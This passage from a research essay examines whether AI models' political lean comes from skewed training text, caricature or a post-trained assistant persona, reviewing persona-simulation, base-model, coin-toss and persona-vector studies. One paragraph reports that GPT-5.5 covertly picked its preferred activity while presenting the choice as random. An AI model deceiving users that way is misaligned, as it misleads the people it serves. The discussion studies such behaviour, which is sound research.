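Shor and colleagues also found that changing the order of the facts in a profile, while keeping the wording the same, could shift the estimate of public opinion by ten points or more. A shift that large could easily hide the remainders in the table, so a difference of a few points in a study that uses only one order can't be evidence of a persona.

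How a prompt introduces a person can also determine which stereotypes appear. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five post-trained models on 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. They used nine types of prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of indicating the group. When the models described themselves as Black people, they overused words such as "resilience" and "strength". OLMo-2-32B wrote 99 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when an English prompt told it to think of a Hispanic person, but practically all of them in English when the same information came up in an interview.

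Lutz and colleagues then asked the models 100 of the Pew questions for eight of the groups. The best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.13 from the real answers, compared with 0.25 for random ones. Its distance was smallest for Black Americans, at 0.12, and largest for White Americans, at 0.15 for women and 0.16 for men. The larger distance for White Americans is only weak evidence against their having written most of the corpus, because this measure also depends on how divided each group is.

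Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random answers, probably because they were overconfident. Llama put more than 99.9 percent of the probability on one option in 88 percent of cases, though it was good at identifying the overall majority opinion.

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) introduces a test that needs no human data. The test asks models to rate how much claims would harm particular groups if false, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If these labels only select among the authors that the model has learned to imitate, the average person's rating must lie between the man's and the woman's.

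The average answer was often outside the range. The paper reports results for four models on four divisive topics, such as abortion and illegal immigration, with four wordings of the request for an average opinion. The average answer was plausibly within the range for all four wordings in only 2 of the 16 combinations of model and topic. In 11, it was outside the range for every wording.

These failures count against simple versions of both explanations. A persona with a constant influence would pull all three answers toward its own view, which would leave the average answer between the other two. The failures make more sense if a label changes the kind of text the model produces. A chatbot asked for an average opinion may answer in its usual assistant voice, whereas one asked to answer "as a woman" may produce a portrayal of women.

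The models also exaggerated the difference between men and women in some cases and understated it in others. Neumann and colleagues compared the models' ratings of claims about abortion with those of a small human sample. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 exaggerated the gap, while GPT-4, Llama 3 and two other models made it too small. On illegal immigration, GPT-3.5's gap was too wide in the June 2023 version and too narrow in the November version. A persona, or a predictor that gives the label little weight, could make the gap too small, but neither would exaggerate it.

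Caricature and a persona can partly cancel each other, so researchers need to test groups on both sides. Suppose simulated conservatives are 4 points too far right and simulated progressives are 12 points too far left. If caricature pushes both groups outward by the same amount, it moves each group 8 points, and a shared shift moves both 4 points to the left. A study of conservatives alone would have found a small error to the right and missed the shift.

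### Profiles written by a model

Adding detail to a description can even increase the lean, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They used six models to generate about a million profiles of imaginary Americans. The simplest profiles contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the others, a model either added facts such as income and occupation, sometimes with political views and leisure interests as well, or wrote a free-form biography.

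In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and chose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris for each imaginary voter. The census profiles came closest to the real result. The more model-written material the profiles included, the further left the vote moved, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted in the same way. Outside politics, imaginary voters with more detailed profiles tended to choose an environmentally friendly car that cost $10,000 more and to prefer the film *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

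This result may not count against the skew explanation. That explanation predicts that more information about the writer will reduce the lean, but the model made up the added details, so they gave it no information about real voters. A lean could enter both when the model wrote the profile and when it chose a candidate. If a model gives too many profiles Democratic views, even a perfectly accurate simulation of those profiles will produce too many Democratic votes.

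The style of the profiles may matter too. Li and colleagues found that the longer profiles were more positive and subjective. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. A predictor could use this tone as a clue to the person's politics, just as it would use a stated occupation. The tone could equally reflect the persona of the model that wrote the profiles.

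To find out where the lean comes from, researchers could first compare the parties named in the profiles with real party membership in each state. They could then replace the invented biographies with real ones of the same length. If the leftward drift disappeared, the invented details would be the cause.

### Increasing amounts of a person's own writing

A decisive test would use base models, because a post-trained model may answer as the assistant whatever the prompt contains. It would also need long samples of authentic writing by people who have answered a political survey. Researchers would give the model 0, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 words of a person's writing, and each time compare its predicted answers with that person's own. The samples should not mention the policies in the survey, or the model could copy the answers without inferring anything about the author.

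The authors should include conservatives and progressives, because different sources of error affect the two sides differently.

| Source of error | Conservative authors | Progressive authors | With more authentic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from skewed text | Too far left | Too far right | Shrinks to zero |
| Caricature | Too far right | Too far left | Shrinks as the text looks less like an outsider's portrait |
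| Left-leaning persona | Too far left | Too far left, unless the author is further left than the persona | Levels off at the same share of the distance to the persona's views |
| Weak inference | Too far left | Too far right | Levels off, for non-political traits as well |

Weak inference is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a persona. A small base model may be unable to learn more about an author after the first few hundred words, and its remainder would then level off too. Researchers can check for this by having the model predict nonpolitical facts, such as the author's age or whether they have children. If those predictions keep improving while the political ones stay off target in the same direction, a persona becomes the better explanation. Testing larger base models would also help distinguish the two.

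The study would also have to be large. With one yes-or-no question per person, 400 people would give the average remainder to within about 5 points, and getting within 2 points would take about 2,500. Asking each person more questions would help, but an extra question would add less information than an extra person, because each person's opinions are linked. Researchers would also need to shuffle the answer options, since reversing them in the experiment by Williams and colleagues moved the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

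A 2024 study by Park and others used part of this design. According to Lutz and colleagues, it added interview material to the descriptions of people. Shor and colleagues report that the resulting simulations reproduced participants' survey answers with high accuracy, judged against the answers the participants themselves gave two weeks later. This suggests that rich, authentic material can overcome much of a model's default lean. But simulations can be highly accurate and still err slightly and consistently to the left, so the direction of the remaining errors matters more here than their number.

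Of the studies discussed here, the third experiment in *Out of One, Many* comes closest to the decisive test. A base model predicted a real person's twelfth survey answer from the other eleven. The experiment falls short because it used survey answers instead of the person's own prose and always gave the model the same amount of evidence. Repeating it with one, three, six and eleven answers, and recording the direction of the errors, would show whether the remaining lean shrinks as the evidence grows.

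## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

A base model and the assistant built from it have learned from the same corpus. If only the assistant leans left, that corpus cannot be the whole explanation. If both lean left equally, post-training is probably not the cause. Researchers can compare the two versions of any model whose developer has released both, without knowing who wrote the corpus.

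Post-training often makes answers firmer, which can strengthen a weak lean without adding any political content. Suppose a base model gives the left-wing answer 60 percent of the time on one question, 50 percent on a second and 40 percent on a third. One kind of post-training only sharpens these answers, by raising the odds of each left-wing answer to the fifth power. Another creates a left-leaning assistant, by multiplying those odds by five.

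| Left-wing answers from the base model | After sharpening | After training a left-leaning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 40% | 12% | 77% |

On the first question, the two kinds of training have the same effect. Their effects differ only on questions where the base model is undecided or leans right. Sharpening never moves an answer across the 50 percent mark, so if an assistant takes the opposite side from its base model, post-training has done more than sharpen the base model's lean.

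*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of OLMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on seven political questions. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on the answers to most questions but reversed the direction of the lean on a few. In both Llama models, it reversed the lean on a question about stay-at-home parenting. The base models were hard to test because they didn't answer "yes" or "no" at all without examples in the prompt.

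### Political tests of both versions

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series, ten times each. Most of the questionnaires placed the chat models left of centre. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale, where −10 is fully left-wing or fully libertarian. The base models scored close to the centre, as did randomly chosen answers.

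The base models' scores are hard to interpret because they match those of random answers. On average, 42 percent of the base models' responses contained no valid answer, compared with 11 percent for the chat models. Rozado repeated such questions up to ten times and used another language model to identify the option each response chose. That model's classifications agreed with Rozado's own for only 56 percent of a sample of base model responses, compared with 93 percent for chat models. If the other 44 percent of recorded answers were effectively random, a base model that gave left-wing answers 70 percent of the time would appear to give them only 61 percent of the time.

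Rozado calls the results for base models inconclusive. A score near the centre can come from moderate answers or from left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out, and the base models' scores appeared to come from the latter. Both a mixture of authors and random answering would produce such scores.

A year later, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three measures that don't use questionnaires. The models wrote policy recommendations and commented on 290 public figures. Rozado counted phrases typical of Democrats' or Republicans' speeches in Congress, and had a language model judge the politics of the recommendations and the tone of the comments. On all three measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the chat models leaned further left. On questionnaires, the base models again scored near the centre. When Rozado combined all four measures, every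 base model leaned less than the least biased of the 20 chat models.

We would expect this if the corpus is somewhat skewed and post-training adds to the lean. But the lean in the base models is small enough for measurement problems to matter. Rozado points out that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". The language model that judged the recommendations and comments may itself lean left.

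Faulborn and colleagues also found that the post-trained versions were to the left of their base models in all three families of open models they tested (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral). *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions.

A similar gap exists outside party politics. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a study in which post-trained models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while base models showed much weaker effects. It also cites work from 2024 in which models showed little open prejudice when a text named a person's race, but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. This bias was particularly strong in models trained with human feedback. Post-training may change what a model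 writes when a text names a group, but not what the model associates with that group. If the models had a unified persona with egalitarian views, those views should have appeared whether the text named the person's race or only suggested it through dialect.

### One base model, two assistants

Another way to use a shared corpus is to give the same base model two different kinds of post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They trained one copy of each model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

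On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The pretraining corpus was the same both times, so the difference must come from the example conversations, though neither collection was designed to teach political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models more neutral because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides in those conversations. An assistant's stance can therefore depend on which earlier chatbot wrote its training examples.

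Training on preference comparisons came next and usually changed the stances less. The preferred and rejected replies in a standard dataset tended to take similar positions, so the comparisons provided little signal for changing the model's stances. However, one of the three training methods raised support on climate questions by 27 points.

These experiments show that a corpus doesn't determine the stance of the assistant built on it. But because all the base models had learned from broadly similar web text, the experiments can't rule out that the corpus has some influence. The two collections could also have drawn out different characters that the base model could already imitate, as the persona selection account would predict.

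### Consistent answers and undecided ones

If a unified persona existed before post-training, a base model's answers to related questions should be consistent. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, seems at first to support the idea of such a persona. They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, with several related questions on each, and measured how much a model's answers varied within a topic. The questions on euthanasia, for example, included whether it is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal.

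The measure is 0 if the model gives the same probabilities of support and opposition on every question about a topic. It reaches about 0.46 if the model switches from certain support to certain opposition. The table shows the results for US topics in English.

| | Mean inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
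| People (84 participants) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The base model appears to be the most consistent of the three. But the measure compares probabilities, so a model that is undecided on every question, with a 50 percent chance of support each time, gets a perfect score of 0. A model whose probability of supporting euthanasia falls from 67 percent on one question to 33 percent on the next has changed sides, but it scores only 0.12, the same as the base model's average. For people, Moore and colleagues could record only the answer each person chose, so any change of side counted in full.

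Researchers therefore cannot use the score to tell a mixture of authors from a persona. In the invented country, the pure predictor supports the three policies 62.5, 59.5 and 61 percent of the time, so its inconsistency is about 0.01, close to the 0 of a character who firmly supports all three. To separate the two, researchers would need to report how firm the answers are as well as how much they vary.

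The differences between topics fit the idea that the base model was mostly undecided. The post-trained model's answers hardly varied on women's rights (a score of 0) but varied a great deal on euthanasia (about 0.4). The people in the study were also much more consistent on some topics than on others. The base model scored about 0.1 on women's rights and 0.2 on euthanasia. If its answers were always close to an even split, its scores would be low on every topic, whatever the training text contained.

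### A coin toss in the user's own words

Questionnaires record the answers a model gives as the assistant. To test whether the assistant's preferences also affect other text, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message. In the message, the user says a coin toss will decide which task the assistant gets. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model writes the next word as the user, not as the assistant.

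In earlier tests by Anthropic, the dice problem was among the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

Marks and colleagues then made 50 versions of the message. They paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five that the model tends to avoid, and swapped heads and tails in half of the versions so that a habit of writing "heads" could not explain the result. The post-trained model gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave that outcome a probability near 50 percent.

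Corpus skew predicts no lean here, because writers of every age, income and party agree that a fair coin lands heads half the time. Any mixture of authors therefore gives the same figure, as with clean drinking water in the invented country. The base model showed no lean, although it had learned from the same novels as the post-trained model, including some in which a coin lands whichever way suits the plot.

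Another possible explanation is that post-training taught the model that users rarely ask for help with poisoning people. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's words in an example conversation, with the user's words as context, so the training gives no direct information about what users are likely to write. The paper also repeated the coin task with other pairs of harmless and harmful tasks. In all six comparisons that involved post-trained models, the assistant's own preferences, measured separately from the network's internal activity, helped predict which tasks produced the largest bias in the user's text.

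In the dice example, the model chose heads 99 percent of the time, excluding other continuations. If the output were a mix of a fair coin and a persona that always picks its preferred outcome, the persona would need to control about 98 percent of the output to reach that rate. In the earlier calculations, a persona controlling only 10 percent was enough to produce a visible lean.

### Why the assistant's preferences reach the user's text

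Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the coin result. The first, the "shoggoth" view, is that the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. The second is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. The third is persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits spread to other personas. This explanation doesn't require the network to have aims of its own.

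In a forum post, Dumas suggests that Claude's persona steers the text toward the outcome it prefers, even outside its own turn. The post compares this with anecdotes about stories written by base models, in which a character introduces a magic book and declares that its contents will shape the rest of the story. What the character writes in the book becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, and the story follows it. Unlike Claude's persona, which comes from training, the character exists only in the story.

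All these explanations fit the coin result, so choosing between them requires evidence from other kinds of text. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models usually write like base models when the text isn't formatted as a chat. Given only a request for a poem about cats, without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. This is evidence against the idea that a character shapes all of the model's output.

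Most exceptions involve extreme harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again with no chat formatting. Developers train assistants intensively to avoid such material, so the effect may be limited to it. The coin experiment also included tasks that the model avoids, so it doesn't show that milder preferences, such as favoring higher taxes, spread in the same way.

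*Value Leakage* (2026) tested milder preferences, but only in the assistant's own replies. When a user asked GPT-5.5 to choose between two activities at random, it favoured the one it preferred and presented the choice as random. When it had access to a computer's clock, it often read the time before deciding which times would stand for which activity. This shows that an assistant can covertly act on preferences about harmless matters, but not that those preferences affect text in other voices.

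Researchers could easily adapt the coin experiment to politics. The user could promise an essay in favour of higher taxes if the coin lands heads and one against them if it lands tails. A lean toward either side could not come from the opinions of the people who wrote the corpus, because they agree that heads and tails are equally likely. The researchers could then put the toss in a newspaper report or a short story, where no assistant is present. If the lean persisted there, it would be much stronger evidence for a unified persona than any questionnaire provides.

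Bang and colleagues' simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones, so political leakage is probably weaker than in the dice example, at least when the prompt describes a character.

### Traits as directions inside the network

Researchers can also look for a persona in the network's internal activity. A model represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in every layer. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in this space correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as politeness.

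Chen and others (2025) showed how to find "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. To find the vector for "evil", researchers use one set of prompts that instructs the model to behave in an evil way and another that instructs it to behave harmlessly. A second model checks that each reply shows the intended trait. The researchers then average the activations for each set and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes, called steering, makes its text more evil.

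According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and others found that instructions, examples in a prompt and further training can all strengthen or weaken a trait through the same vectors. This suggests that training a model on evil replies works in a similar way to showing it evil replies in a prompt. The finding fits the view that both give the model evidence about who is speaking. One explanation of emergent misalignment is based on the same view.

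Moskvoretskii and colleagues found vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in OLMo 3 long before post-training. They tested versions of the model saved at different points in training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about him. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, though humour developed much more slowly than the other traits. Vectors from the early versions could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the traits could be brought out. Training on example conversations weakened impoliteness, and training on preference comparisons weakened evil and sycophancy.

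Other evidence also suggests that post-training mostly reuses what the base model has learned. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which less than 1 percent of the features researchers identified in a post-trained model were specific to it. Many of these exceptions concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters instead of single traits. They instructed post-trained versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 to play 275 roles each, from consultant and teacher to ghost and hive. For every role, they collected 1,200 replies, discarded those that were out of character and averaged the model's activations over the rest. They calculated the directions along which these averages differed most.

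The main direction was very similar in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and roles such as reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona was close to the second end, only 0.03 away on a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, but it was far from either end in the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the assistant's activations and the average of the other roles' activations.

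Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still called itself Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

Lu and colleagues looked for the axis in base models too. When given replies written by the post-trained version of Gemma, the base version represented the differences between roles in almost the same way as the post-trained version. They also steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 along the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end led to completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis apparently begins as a representation of helpful people, and post-training adds the idea that the helper is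 an AI.

The Gemma comparison shows that the base model can tell a consultant's prose from a ghost's when it reads them. It doesn't show that the model writes as a consultant by default, or that base models already have an assistant persona with opinions of its own. The axis also provides little evidence about politics. The traits closest to the assistant included calm, patient and methodical, and in Gemma also "moderate". If careful, helpful people in the corpus tend to hold left-leaning views, steering a base model toward the assistant end should also move its political answers to the left. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, but their method would allow it.

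The assistant's position on the axis can still shift after post-training. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or editing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position. A persona that influenced everything the model wrote should be harder to shift.

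### A direction for political parties

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction that does concern politics. Tam gave the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier to identify each author's party from the model's activations. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier ranked the Republican's tweet as the more Republican 94.5 percent of the time. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right 64.4 percent of the time, partly because many tweets had no political content.

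Steering along this direction changed the model's opinions. When continuing a sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, the model praised the plan if steered toward the Democrats and called it a nightmare for taxpayers if steered toward the Republicans. But it argued against repealing Obamacare in both cases and only changed whom it cited.

Tam also removed the direction from the activations. Some sentences became neutral, but others still leaned one way. The model took a conservative position when it criticised Medicare for All, and a progressive one when it warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a health crisis. If a left-leaning persona had produced the remaining lean, both answers should have leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean could be spread throughout the network, that the model may need more than one direction to represent party, or that later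 layers may restore what was removed from an earlier one.

A good predictor has to represent the author's politics in some way, because a Republican's tweet continues differently from a Democrat's, so finding such a direction is no evidence for a persona. Andreas's small network also represented its three types of encyclopedia author. Steering can reverse an opinion, which shows that the language model uses this information when it writes, but a good predictor should do that too.

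### The position in unrelated text

A model's position on a left-right direction in its activations is more informative when the text has nothing to do with politics. If the model has a unified persona with left-leaning views, its activations should stay on the left side while it writes a recipe, a football report or a repair manual, and also while it writes a speech by a conservative character.

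To indicate an underlying persona, the left lean would have to persist as the text gave more evidence that the writer was on the right, as in the earlier test with a named author. A left-leaning position in a recipe would not be enough, because a model that only predicts text may also lean left by default.

Researchers would have to run the test on a base model and its post-trained version, using the same passages. If only the post-trained version had a persistent position on the left, persona leakage would be the likely explanation. If both had one, post-training could not be the only cause. Researchers would also have to check that the position affects what the model writes, because activations can contain information that a model hardly uses, as the gap between Tam's classifier and the model's own guesses suggests.

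*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examined a related question about preferences in general. It used probes, simple formulas that estimate from the activations how much the model favours a task. It trained each probe while the model played one persona and applied it while the model played another. In all 30 pairings of six personas, the predictions were closer to the preferences of the persona the probe had learned from. If the Assistant's preferences lay behind every role, the predictions should have been drawn toward them. The predictions bore some resemblance to the Assistant's preferences, but the analysis found that the Assistant was "not a special attractor".

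This seems to conflict with the coin experiment, in which the assistant's preferences did affect another speaker's text. But in the coin experiment, the user has no described personality and the assistant will have to do the task, whereas in the probe study the model has a different character to play. The assistant's preferences may mainly affect a speaker's text when that speaker's own preferences are unspecified. If so, leakage would resemble the influence of a default author that post-training has changed, and a detailed enough description of the speaker should remove it.
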